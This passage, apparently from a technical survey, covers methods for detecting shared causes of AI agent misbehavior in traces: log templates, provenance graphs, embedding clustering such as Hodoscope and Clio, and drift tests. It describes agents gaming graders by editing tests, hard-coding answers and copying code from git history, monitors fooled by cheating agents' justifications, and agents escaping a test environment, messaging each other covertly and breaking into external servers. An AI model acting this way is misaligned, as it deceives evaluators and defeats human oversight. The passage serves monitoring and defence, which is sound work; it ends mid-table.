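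Every run in this toy experiment has the same input. When runs work on different tasks, many branches in the map reflect the task, and the investigator has to separate these from branches that reflect a fault.

A provenance graph records dependencies more directly by linking each tool call to the files and values it used and produced. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from ordinary traces. It adds a link when a later call mentions something that identifies an earlier output, such as a file name or web address. Weaker matches, such as a shared search term, are only candidates, and a language model proposes which to accept. The system then aligns several runs by merging calls that use similar tools on similar inputs and have similar neighbors in the graph. The merged graph shows how many runs include each step, which makes detours by single runs easy to spot.

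This could help where the order of calls alone is misleading, since neighboring calls in the log may be unrelated. But AgentTrails is a prototype. Its developers have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand, and have not yet published a full evaluation or tested the system on very large collections.

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in STRACE, a system that improves an agent's instructions by analyzing its failures. A language model first reads the agent's source code and maps which modules depend on which. It then reads one trace and writes a program to parse all the others, much as DeepParse's model writes masks once for a whole log. STRACE uses the parsed traces to compute how often the whole task fails when a given module reports an error. It also searches for path patterns, which are sequences of module calls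 that recur in failed runs, such as a module repeatedly calling the same tool without progress or a sequence that keeps ending in a timeout.

STRACE groups the failed runs by error and path pattern and picks a few representatives from each group. In each representative, it follows the dependencies backward from the point where the failure became visible. In one experiment on software verification, it selected 25 traces and attributed 12 of the failures to a different module from the one where they appeared. If STRACE's diagnoses are right, sorting runs by their last error would have put these 12 in the wrong group.

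The improved instructions raised the agent's success rate on that benchmark from 42.5% to 58.5%. In a separate comparison, the full system reached 56% at a cost of $2.96. Removing the grouping and selection of traces lowered the success rate to 46% and raised the cost to $8.45, while removing the backward tracing lowered the success rate to 54%. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from choosing which failures to read, which is the part that depends on parsed events.

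STRACE is limited as a tool for finding misbehavior because it needs access to the agent's code, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, and because it starts from runs that failed. When modules fail without reporting an error, it relies on the final outcome and the path pattern, but a run in which the agent fools its grader is recorded as a success. The path patterns could still be useful for such runs if an investigator had another way to identify them.

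### Templates in the invented example

Suppose the organization has written good masks, so that each of the four actions has exactly one template. This is generous, given how badly generated code parses. The templates give these results in week 2:

| Template | Runs matched | Of these, misbehaving | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a test file | 348 | 48 | 13.8% | 40% |
| Hard-code an answer | 236 | 36 | 15.3% | 30% |
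| Overwrite a results file | 174 | 24 | 13.8% | 20% |
| Run a helper script | 912 | 12 | 1.3% | 10% |

The first three templates together match 758 runs, of which 108 misbehave. That gives a precision of 14.2% and a recall of 90%. At ten minutes per run, a person would need about 126 hours to read all 758.

A more accurate parser would not improve these figures, because permitted and forbidden test edits produce the same event. The parser has already put every test edit in the right group, and 300 of the 348 runs in that group are legitimate. A rule based only on the template has to flag all 348 runs or none.

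When normal and anomalous log lines share a template, the difference between them is sometimes in a value that the template hides. Peng and colleagues collected 2,766 normal and 2,415 anomalous lines with shared templates from a supercomputer's log. They gave a language model the full text of each line, along with similar past lines and explanations of why those were normal or not. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90% to 92%. This shows that much of the information missing from the templates was still in the raw text, though the method needs labeled examples from the same system.

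Honest and dishonest test edits leave the same line in the log. The difference is usually elsewhere in the run, for example in what the user asked for. The order of events may give a hint if honest agents tend to read the specification before they change a test, but someone still has to compare the edit with the instructions to be sure. For the helper scripts, the difference is in a file that the log doesn't contain, so neither the raw text nor the order of events is enough.

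Templates also don't connect the four lists of runs, so nothing in them suggests that the 120 misbehaving runs share a cause.

### Where templates are useful

Extracting templates takes little compute. At the speed He and colleagues measured, Drain would parse a million lines in about half a minute without calling a language model. In the invented example, a first pass with three templates reduces 10,000 runs to 758 and loses only a tenth of the misbehaving ones. A slower method that needs more compute can then process those 758 in full.

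Templates also work well as exact signatures of problems that someone has already understood. Drain3 can match new lines against known templates without creating or changing any. An engineer who has found one agent adding a configuration file that turns failed tests into passes can search every other run for the same file. Anthropic's scan of its transcripts for web addresses, described in a later section, was a similar pattern search. But such a signature identifies only one strategy. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a search for the configuration file would have missed the models that exploited the same grader by ending the test program early.

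The same mode can also reveal new behavior, because it returns no match for a line that fits no known template. Unmatched lines are worth checking in tool calls, where new templates are rare, but not in reasoning text, where nearly every line would be unmatched.

Finally, templates turn traces into numbers that other methods can use. Clustering can use each run's count vector, and the tests described under drift can use weekly totals. In the example, the test-editing template matches 300 runs in week 1 and 348 in week 2, a rise that a reader couldn't see in any single trace.

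## Clustering traces by embeddings

In the parsing example, Drain gave separate templates to "The grader only reads results.json" and "Only results.json matters for grading", although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm can use these lists to group traces by meaning instead of exact wording.

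### From system logs to conversations

Engineers traditionally searched the logs of a failed service for words like "error" and "exception". *Log Clustering based Problem Identification for Online Service Systems* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a faster method called LogCluster. It groups similar log sequences, picks a representative of each group, and checks the representatives against a store of sequences seen before, so engineers read only the new ones. *Identifying Impactful Service System Problems via Log Analysis* (He and Lin, 2018) points out that most logs describe normal operation and only a few reveal a serious problem, so the largest clusters are usually the least interesting. Agent traces present the same difficulty.

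*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) clusters conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio embeds the answers, clusters them, has a model write a title for each cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

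Clio also revealed causes that were not visible in any single conversation. One large cluster held requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Both causes left similar text in every conversation, but a flawed grader may not, because agents can exploit it in different ways.

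### Choosing what to cluster

An analyst must first decide what each point in the clustering represents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) clusters single actions, meaning tool calls with their results. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the security company Rival, clusters steps, which also include messages. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clusters only the agent's answers, and a worked example from OpenAI, described below, clusters whole runs.

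Small units, such as single actions, suit misbehavior that is visible in one action. In one of Hodoscope's datasets, 79 of 4,006 actions (2.0%) were lookups of a project's past changes, where the agent could find the answer to its task. A summary of a whole run could easily omit such a step. But a single action lacks context. The scheduling agent that canceled a patient's appointment before finding a new one made only ordinary calls, but in the wrong order. Clustering whole runs could in principle capture this kind of error if the text representing each run preserves the order of the calls.

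*Divergent Paths* (2026) keeps both the individual steps and their order. It takes up to 50 runs of one task, joins the embedding of each action to the embedding of its result, and clusters the steps. Each run then becomes a path through the clusters. Staying within one task prevents differences between tasks from dominating the result, but the clusters then can't connect runs on different tasks. An investigator needs those connections if the cause is a disposition.

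### Why raw text groups runs by task

Most words in a trace are about the task. An agent looking up a function in Django, a web framework, will mention different files, classes and concepts from one doing the same in SymPy, a mathematics library. The embeddings of these two lookups may therefore be further apart than those of two quite different actions in Django. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the failures of language models, describes the same problem with prompts, where embedding the prompt alone groups failures by topic and mixes different kinds of error. *ProbeLLM* therefore embeds the prompt together with the model's output and the checker's verdict.

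Hodoscope instead has a language model summarize each action in two lines of about ten words, the first describing what the agent did and the second its likely motive. The prompt forbids the names of libraries, files and functions, and requires the model to describe a failed action as failed. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a Django file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the motive given as inspecting the surrounding logic. The researchers adjusted the prompt on 19 ordinary actions until similar actions in different projects had similar embeddings.

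Summarizing a trace does not always remove information about its task. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had a language model describe in its own words what went wrong in each failed run of a team of agents, then clustered the descriptions. It settled on 16 clusters, the smallest number at which each cluster was dominated by a single family of tasks. Splitting the clusters further divided the task types more finely but revealed no new ways of failing.

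Summaries can also remove evidence. If the agent edits the grader, "edited a source file" leaves out the most important detail, the file's name. The motive in a summary is also a guess, because the summarizing model is given the action and its result but not the user's instructions. An honest and a dishonest test edit could both be summarized as "changed an expected value in a test, for matching current behavior".

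Dar's system, Taxi, embeds each step directly instead of summarizing it first, so it can cover millions of steps without a language model reading each one. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code can influence the clusters even if they reveal little about the agent's behavior.

### From embeddings to labeled clusters

Embeddings have too many dimensions to plot, and many clustering algorithms work poorly on them directly. Analysts therefore often reduce the number of dimensions first, usually to two, with methods such as t-SNE or UMAP. These methods place texts with similar embeddings close together, so neighbors on the resulting map are usually similar, but the distance between two far-apart groups is a poor measure of how different they are.

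Two clustering algorithms are common. For k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm places that many centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Every point ends up in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. HDBSCAN finds dense regions of points and leaves out the remaining points as noise. The analyst sets the minimum cluster size.

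Analysts can overlook rare behavior with either algorithm. *Semantic Feature Analysis* applied k-means to 98 answers from an agent that controls access to a system. Two clusters held 58 and 37 answers, and three held one answer each. The paper treated these three as negligible, which is reasonable for improving typical runs, but an answer alone in its cluster may come from a run that misbehaved.

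An algorithm can also split one behavior across several clusters, as Tamkin and colleagues note of Clio. Taxi has a tool that lists pairs of clusters whose centers have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (a score of 1 means they point in the same direction), and an analyst can merge these pairs. Merging repairs accidental splits of one strategy, but it would not join test edits with overwritten results files, because the two actions differ in meaning even when the same flaw caused both.

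The last step is labeling. In Taxi's simplest mode, a language model names each cluster from a few steps near its center, without seeing the other clusters. In the invented example, a cluster of all 348 runs with test edits would contain 48 that misbehave. There is a 64% chance that three runs drawn at random from this cluster would all be legitimate, in which case the label would describe ordinary test maintenance. A reader would need to sample 20 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that misbehaves. In Taxi's more careful mode, a coding agent also reads steps at the edge of each cluster, where a mixture is easier to spot. *The Collaboration Tax* addressed vague labels by banning words such as "verification" and "communicate" from cluster names.

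### OpenAI's worked example

OpenAI and the consultancy Slalom published a worked example of the whole pipeline, in which a team of simulated agents decides whether orders for electric cars can go ahead. Of 1,000 simulated orders, 992 left complete traces. Automatic checks grade each run on five points, such as whether the right specialist agents took part. A program then reduces each trace to a short document listing the type of order, the handoffs between agents, any recorded problems and the outcome. It embeds the documents from runs that show some sign of trouble, reduces the embeddings with UMAP, and clusters them with HDBSCAN. By default, a cluster needs at least 24 runs.

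The labels consist of terms that distinguish a cluster from the rest. A simple version of the score for a term *t* in cluster *k* is

score(*t*, *k*) = tf(*t*, *k*) × log((1 + *N*) / (1 + df(*t*)))

Here tf is how often the term occurs in the cluster, df is the number of clusters or documents that contain it, and *N* is the total number of clusters or documents compared. A term scores high if it is frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere. The resulting patterns include rerouted orders, pricing problems, and wheels that don't match the car's trim.

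OpenAI's guide emphasizes that the contents of the trace document determine what the clustering can find. For example, clustering can reveal routing problems if the documents list handoffs. These documents also list the type of order, so some clusters may mostly reproduce a label that the simulation had already recorded.

For one pattern, the program then works backward from the point where the problem surfaced and ranks earlier events as possible causes. The ranking gives a weight of 0.4 to closeness to that point, 0.3 to how often the event recurs in runs with the same pattern, 0.2 to how much it connects parts of the run, and 0.1 to the role of the agent or tool. OpenAI presents the ranking as a guide to what an engineer should inspect first, not as proof of a cause.

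Two of these choices would matter in a search for misbehavior. As with STRACE, runs that fool their grader look successful, so they may never enter the analysis. With a minimum cluster size of 24, the 12 misbehaving runs with helper scripts in the invented example could not form their own cluster.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope adds a comparison between groups of runs. Zhong and colleagues assume that misbehavior usually varies between groups. For example, one model may exploit a flaw that others miss, or cheat on one benchmark but not on another. A reviewer should therefore look first at actions that are more common in one group than in the others, whether or not they are rare overall.

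After summarizing and embedding the actions, Hodoscope places them on a flat map with t-SNE. It then estimates how densely each group occupies each part of the map, by putting a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averaging the bumps within the group. The density difference for group *g* at a point *p* is

Δ<sub>g</sub>(*p*) = f<sub>g</sub>(*p*) − (1 / (*K* − 1)) × Σ f<sub>g′</sub>(*p*)

where f<sub>g</sub> is the density of group *g*, *K* is the number of groups, and the sum runs over all the other groups. Suppose the density at some point is 0.30 for one model and 0.02 and 0.04 for two others. The difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. Hodoscope colors regions with a positive difference red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

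Hodoscope can also produce a list of actions to read in order. The first is the action with the largest density difference. After that, each remaining action *i* gets the score

score(*i*) = w(Δ<sub>g</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*)) × (distance from *x<sub>i</sub>* to the nearest action already on the list)

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the action's position on the map. The weight w rescales positive differences to between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones to between 0 and 0.1. For example, an action with a weight of 0.9 that lies 0.2 from one already listed scores 0.18. An action with a weight of 0.5 that lies 1.0 away scores 0.5 and comes first. The list therefore moves on to other distinctive regions instead of showing the same cluster again and again, which is useful when one cause produces several strategies.

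A person decides whether an action is misbehavior. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* reports that language models used as monitors often accepted a cheating agent's elaborate justification. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed an action that retrieved the answer from a project's history and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after it was told about the exploit.

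### Results on three sets of traces

The researchers tested Hodoscope on over 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. On each benchmark, they compared a target group, known or later found to contain misbehavior, with one or more other groups. Fixed rules counted an action as misbehavior if it read the project's history on Commit0 or SWE-bench, or edited a test file on ImpossibleBench. The lower half of the table gives the average position of the first misbehaving action in the order a reviewer would read the actions.

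| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | MiniMax-M2.5 | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | iQuest-Coder-V1 |
| Compared with | 14 other models | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 4 other models |
| Actions in target group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Of these, misbehaving | 163 (17.3%) | 297 (1.1%) | 132 (3.3%) |
| **Position of first misbehaving action** | | | |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
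| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random sampling are about what the base rates predict. When 17.3% of actions misbehave, a reviewer can expect to find one after checking about six actions. Hodoscope shortened the search by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, where misbehavior was rarest.

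Leaving out the summaries moved the first hit on SWE-bench from position 3 to position 31, no better than random order. The effect on the other two benchmarks was smaller. Model quality mattered little. With a summarizer and an embedding model from 2024, the first hits came at positions 2, 2 and 4. Processing 11,855 actions with the default models cost about $35, so a million would cost roughly $3,000.

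Comparing groups, Hodoscope's main idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the tool showed actions from the densest parts of the target group first, which worked almost as well on the other two benchmarks. Even on ImpossibleBench, the position without the comparison varied widely between repetitions, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72.

For the HDBSCAN test, the researchers clustered the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. They used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark, which a real investigator could not do. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so no single setting would have suited all three. Zhong and colleagues say the results were weak because this method can't distinguish an unusual action that occurs once from one that the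 target group repeats often. Hodoscope's density difference ranks the repeated action higher.

These positions measure how soon a reviewer finds one example, not how many of the misbehaving runs they find. On average, the first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list included 5.6 instances of misbehavior on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. An investigator who has found one example still needs another method, such as a template search, to find the rest.

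The examples can also go into the instructions of a judge, a language model that decides whether a trace shows misbehavior, but the results were mixed. Six examples from ImpossibleBench helped two older judges. With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, they reduced the share of cheating runs caught from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the judge focus on those tricks.

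### The flaw in Commit0

Hodoscope also led to the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and has an agent write it again. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that used git, the program that stores a project's past versions. The benchmark had left the full history in place, and the agent looked through it, found the original code and copied it.

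*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the results after OpenHands, which had run the benchmark, removed the history and retested five models.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
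| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, whose score fell by more than 31 points while its running time nearly quadrupled. It is weaker for the other models. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then be only two tasks, which could be chance. DeepSeek's model also became faster, whereas losing a shortcut would probably have slowed it. Neubig reads the smaller drops more cautiously, as a sign that several models made some use of the history.

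Every model had access to the history, but Hodoscope revealed the flaw because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it more than the others did. The SWE-bench traces had a similar, already known flaw, in which outdated environment images for iQuest-Coder-V1 exposed future fixes in the project's history. Hodoscope also found the resulting cluster.

### Several clusters for one cause

On Commit0, the flaw led to one recognizable kind of action, so finding the cluster was nearly the same as finding the cause. ImpossibleBench is a harder test because a single condition, the impossible task, leads to several strategies. Hodoscope showed test edits, special cases and stored state as separate clusters on that benchmark.

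The researchers read 12 actions and identified these strategies in under ten minutes. But two of them, Zhong and Raghunathan, had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew its strategies well, so a newcomer would probably need longer. The average position of 4 in the table covers only test edits, because no simple rule could reliably identify the other strategies.

These clusters lie apart on the map because embeddings are designed to capture meaning, and the actions differ in meaning. The map therefore does not indicate that the clusters have a common cause. All of them are more common on the impossible tasks, but this connection was visible only because the researchers had chosen to compare those tasks with the originals. If they had compared two models on the impossible tasks alone, the map might have shown only that the two models tend to use different tricks.

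Suppose that clustering works perfectly in the invented example, so that each strategy's misbehaving runs form a cluster with no legitimate runs in it. An investigator who mistakes the largest cluster, the 48 runs with test edits, for the whole problem might make the test files read-only. This would leave at least 72 of the 120 runs (60%) unaffected, whereas repairing the grader would stop all 120. Some agents that could no longer edit tests might also switch to another strategy.

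Real clusters would be less pure and could mix honest and dishonest runs, as the templates did. Coloring the map by environment image would help, because three of the four actions are clearly more common on the new image. But that is a comparison of cohorts, which a later section covers.

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that clustering tends to lose the evidence in individual traces and produces reports that are too coarse or poorly supported. In its system, a language model diagnoses each run separately, including the likely root cause, before the system counts how often each type of error occurs. Experts rated its reports 3 to 15 points higher out of 100 than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. However, *TraceSIR* did not test a clustering method, and the papers it cites for the criticism are about medical reports. Hodoscope keeps the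 evidence by letting users open every original action with a click, so the criticism applies better to pipelines in which people read only the cluster labels. Counting error types can split a shared cause in the same way if the model gives each strategy its own error label.

### What clustering misses

Hodoscope's density difference depends on a suitable comparison group. If every group misbehaves equally often, the difference is close to zero. For example, if all 15 models had copied from the project history at the same rate, the cluster of git actions on Commit0 would not have stood out for any of them. Without a second group, a reviewer can still start with the densest regions, but in ordinary use these mostly contain routine work.

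Also, a difference between groups may be harmless. One model may debug differently from another, for example, so a person has to read examples from each red region. The more groups an organization compares, the more harmless differences its reviewers have to read.

All of these methods have difficulty finding very rare behavior. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehavior in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and note that it cannot prove that a behavior is absent. A map with no suspicious cluster is therefore only weak evidence that no run misbehaved.

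## Detecting drift over time

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a measured feature of the runs. If a shared cause appeared on a certain date, for example with a new environment image, some feature of the runs may have changed on that date too. Hodoscope's comparison requires a second group of runs, and most organizations can use their runs from earlier weeks.

To detect drift, an analyst has to choose a feature to track, a reference window to compare it with, a statistical test, and a threshold for raising an alarm.

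### The feature and the reference window

The feature can be a count (such as the number of runs that edit tests), an average (such as tool calls per run), or the embeddings of whole runs. The choice of feature can matter more than the statistics. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for coding agents, measures how close a text's embedding is to a small set of positive and negative anchor texts. Its accuracy depended more on the choice of anchor texts than on the embedding model.

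A badly chosen feature can improve while the agent gets worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well three older models tracked changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, over conversations of 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns. But for GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies to the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation. A model can repeat a wrong figure consistently, so a detector that flags only erratic replies would miss the failure.

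The reference window can be fixed, such as the first month after a launch, or moving, such as the previous week. A fixed window becomes outdated as the agent's legitimate work changes. A moving window adjusts to such changes, but a slow increase in misbehavior can also become part of the baseline and be missed. Longer windows reduce the effect of chance.

### Three tests

For counts, the usual choice is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between two shares by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance:

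z = (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>2</sub>) )

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the shares of runs with the feature in the two windows, n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of runs in each window, and p is the share across the two windows combined. If nothing has changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

Embeddings call for a different test, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of texts by the similarities between pairs. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) gives the formula for its square, which in words is:

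MMD² = average similarity of two week 1 runs + average similarity of two week 2 runs − 2 × average similarity of a week 1 run and a week 2 run

If the three averages are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, MMD² is 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.08. If the weeks don't differ, the averages are equal apart from chance, and the result is close to zero. To find out what values chance produces, an analyst can run a permutation test, which pools the runs, splits them at random many times, and recalculates MMD² for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the difference is probably not due to chance.

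The analyst also chooses how to measure similarity. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits AI providers by the tools their models choose, gives two choices a similarity of 1 if they match and were made on the same type of prompt, and 0 otherwise. MMD² then equals the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of the choices, so no embedding is needed.

MMD can detect changes that nobody thought to count. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) recommends such tests for traffic in which every query looks plausible by itself but the whole window differs slightly from normal. But the result applies to the whole window and doesn't identify the runs responsible. Rare misbehavior also has little effect on MMD. If 1.2% of runs change, the MMD between the two weeks is 1.2% of the MMD between the changed runs and the runs they replaced.

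CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, suits data that arrive continuously. It adds up small excesses over the expected value until they reach an alarm level:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − μ − k)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the new value, μ is the expected value, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. Suppose an organization expects 300 test edits a week, allows for 10 more, and sets the alarm level at 85. If the weekly count rises to 348 and stays there, S grows to 38, then 76, then 114, and the alarm goes off in the third week.

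According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), CUSUM approaches the shortest delay any method can achieve at a given false-alarm rate, but only if its assumptions about the data are right. In the paper's experiment, a version that wrongly assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 features took 41 tokens (pieces of text) to detect the start of a hallucination. A version that learned the distribution took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single run, tracking how surprising several aspects of the agent's behavior are at each step.

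### Alarm thresholds and repeated testing

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but raises more false alarms. False alarms also increase with the number of features. With 100 features and a threshold of 1.96, an analyst can expect five false alarms each week even when nothing has changed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With four features, each test must reach 1.25% instead of 5%, or a z of about 2.50. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at the Bonferroni threshold, divides by one fewer for each result after that, in order of strength, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms, which suits a first screening.

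The choice of correction for multiple tests can change which trends count as significant. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. They tested nine aspects of its performance for a trend over five months. Five had a significant trend before correction, four after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and only one, the structure of the conversation, after the Holm correction.

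Testing the same feature again and again creates the same problem. Şenol derives the smallest drop in a success rate that a monitor can reliably detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is

smallest drop = (1.64 × σ<sub>0</sub> + 0.84 × σ<sub>1</sub>) / √n

where σ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the change, and n is the number of outcomes in the window. With 20 outcomes and a normal success rate of 80%, the drop must be at least 24 percentage points. Checking at each of 67 turns, with the error rate divided among them, raises this to 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers it to 9. Monitoring many runs together is therefore far more sensitive than watching one run closely.

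Careful teams can still get many false alarms. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports on a four-month pilot of a system that tests agents for regressions, meaning declines after a change. Only 8 of the system's 23 alerts were genuine, a precision of 35%.

### Week 2 against week 1

In the invented example, 120 runs in week 2 fool the flawed grader. The z-test gives these results for the four actions, with 10,000 runs in each week:

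| Feature | Week 1 | Week 2 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit tests | 300 | 348 | 1.92 |
| Hard-code answers | 200 | 236 | 1.74 |
| Overwrite a results file | 150 | 174 | 1.34 |
| Use a helper script | 900 | 912 | 0.30 |
| Fool the grader (perfect label) | 0 | 120 | 11.0 |

None of the four actions reaches a z of 1.96, even without a correction for testing several features. Each strategy adds only a few runs to a much larger number of legitimate ones. If an analyst could instead label every run that fooled the grader, the same test on the same 120 runs would give a z of 11.0, which would remain significant after a correction for testing millions of features.

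An analyst can get closer to that result without a perfect label by adding up the first three actions, which gives 650 runs in week 1 and 758 in week 2, for a z of 2.99. The analyst would have to think of combining these three and leaving out the helper scripts, since including them lowers z to 2.31. A longer reference window also helps. With ten earlier weeks like week 1, the z for test edits would be 2.66.

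Labeling the right thing, even imperfectly, works even better. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the runs that fool the grader and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It would flag 100 runs in week 1 and about 195 in week 2, an increase with a z-score of 5.6. About half of the week 2 flags would be wrong, but the increase would still be unmistakable.

### Changes that drift tests miss or confuse

Drift tests cannot detect misbehavior that was present from the first day. If the flawed image had already been used in week 1, both weeks would contain 120 misbehaving runs, and even the perfect label would give a z of about zero. Şenol encountered this problem when accuracy started to fall at the first turn, even in the conversations meant to serve as the reference, which left detectors no normal period to learn from.

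A moving reference window can hide a slow increase. Suppose test edits rise by 10 a week, from 300 to 500 over 20 weeks. Comparing each week with the previous one never gives a z-score above about 0.4, while comparing the last week with the first gives 7.2. An organization can run both comparisons with little extra work.

Harmless changes can also look like misbehavior. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the safety policy as possible sources of drift. Suppose agents edit tests in 11% of maintenance tasks and 1% of all other tasks. If maintenance grows from 20% to 25% of the work, the number of runs with test edits rises from 300 to 350. This increase is larger than the one the flawed grader caused, even though no run has misbehaved. Comparing tasks of the same type removes this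 effect, if the logs record the type.

An agent's model can change without notice, even if its name in the log stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over many requests and looked for shifts in the averages. At six of the ten providers, with 147 endpoints between them, they found 36 likely changes.

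The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But it can't distinguish retraining from a change of hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities it requires.

Edits to an agent's own files can also change its behavior. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) presents a method for predicting whether an edit to an agent's skill file will make the agent more or less inclined to seek out data. The method got the direction right for 91.2% of 68 edits. It could connect a change in behavior to a particular edit, though the published test covers only that one trait.

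The measurement can also drift. In the example above, if a new version of the judge wrongly flagged 2% of runs instead of 1%, the number of flags would double and z would be 5.8, even with no misbehavior. An organization that replaces its judge should therefore have the new version reassess some old runs.

### Drift in a deployed agent

Zhang and Esposito encountered this problem with human judges. Reviewers scored 2,611 of the agent's real interviews, in 14 batches, between March and August 2026. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer on the same batches. This overlap let Zhang and Esposito correct for the difference, and the corrected scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month.

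Much of the movement didn't coincide with any recorded change. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release of new production code. The company might have changed a setting outside its code repository, the provider might have updated the model, or the interviews might have changed. For example, software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, uncertainty about the agent's performance would be as large as the effect of the biggest release. This is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks.

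The same study has an example of a poorly chosen feature. Reviewers' overall impression of a version the company was testing before release fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks. The nine detailed scores barely moved, because the checklist did not cover whatever had gone wrong.

Long measurements of this kind are still scarce. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but its 847 workflows were simulated, so the number depends on the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence of how fast real agents drift.

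### Warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's August technical report describes several warning signs from the weeks before the break-in. Many involved Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages. Agents had started leaving each other messages there, although they were supposed to work separately.

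| Date | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of the messages was still not apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July |
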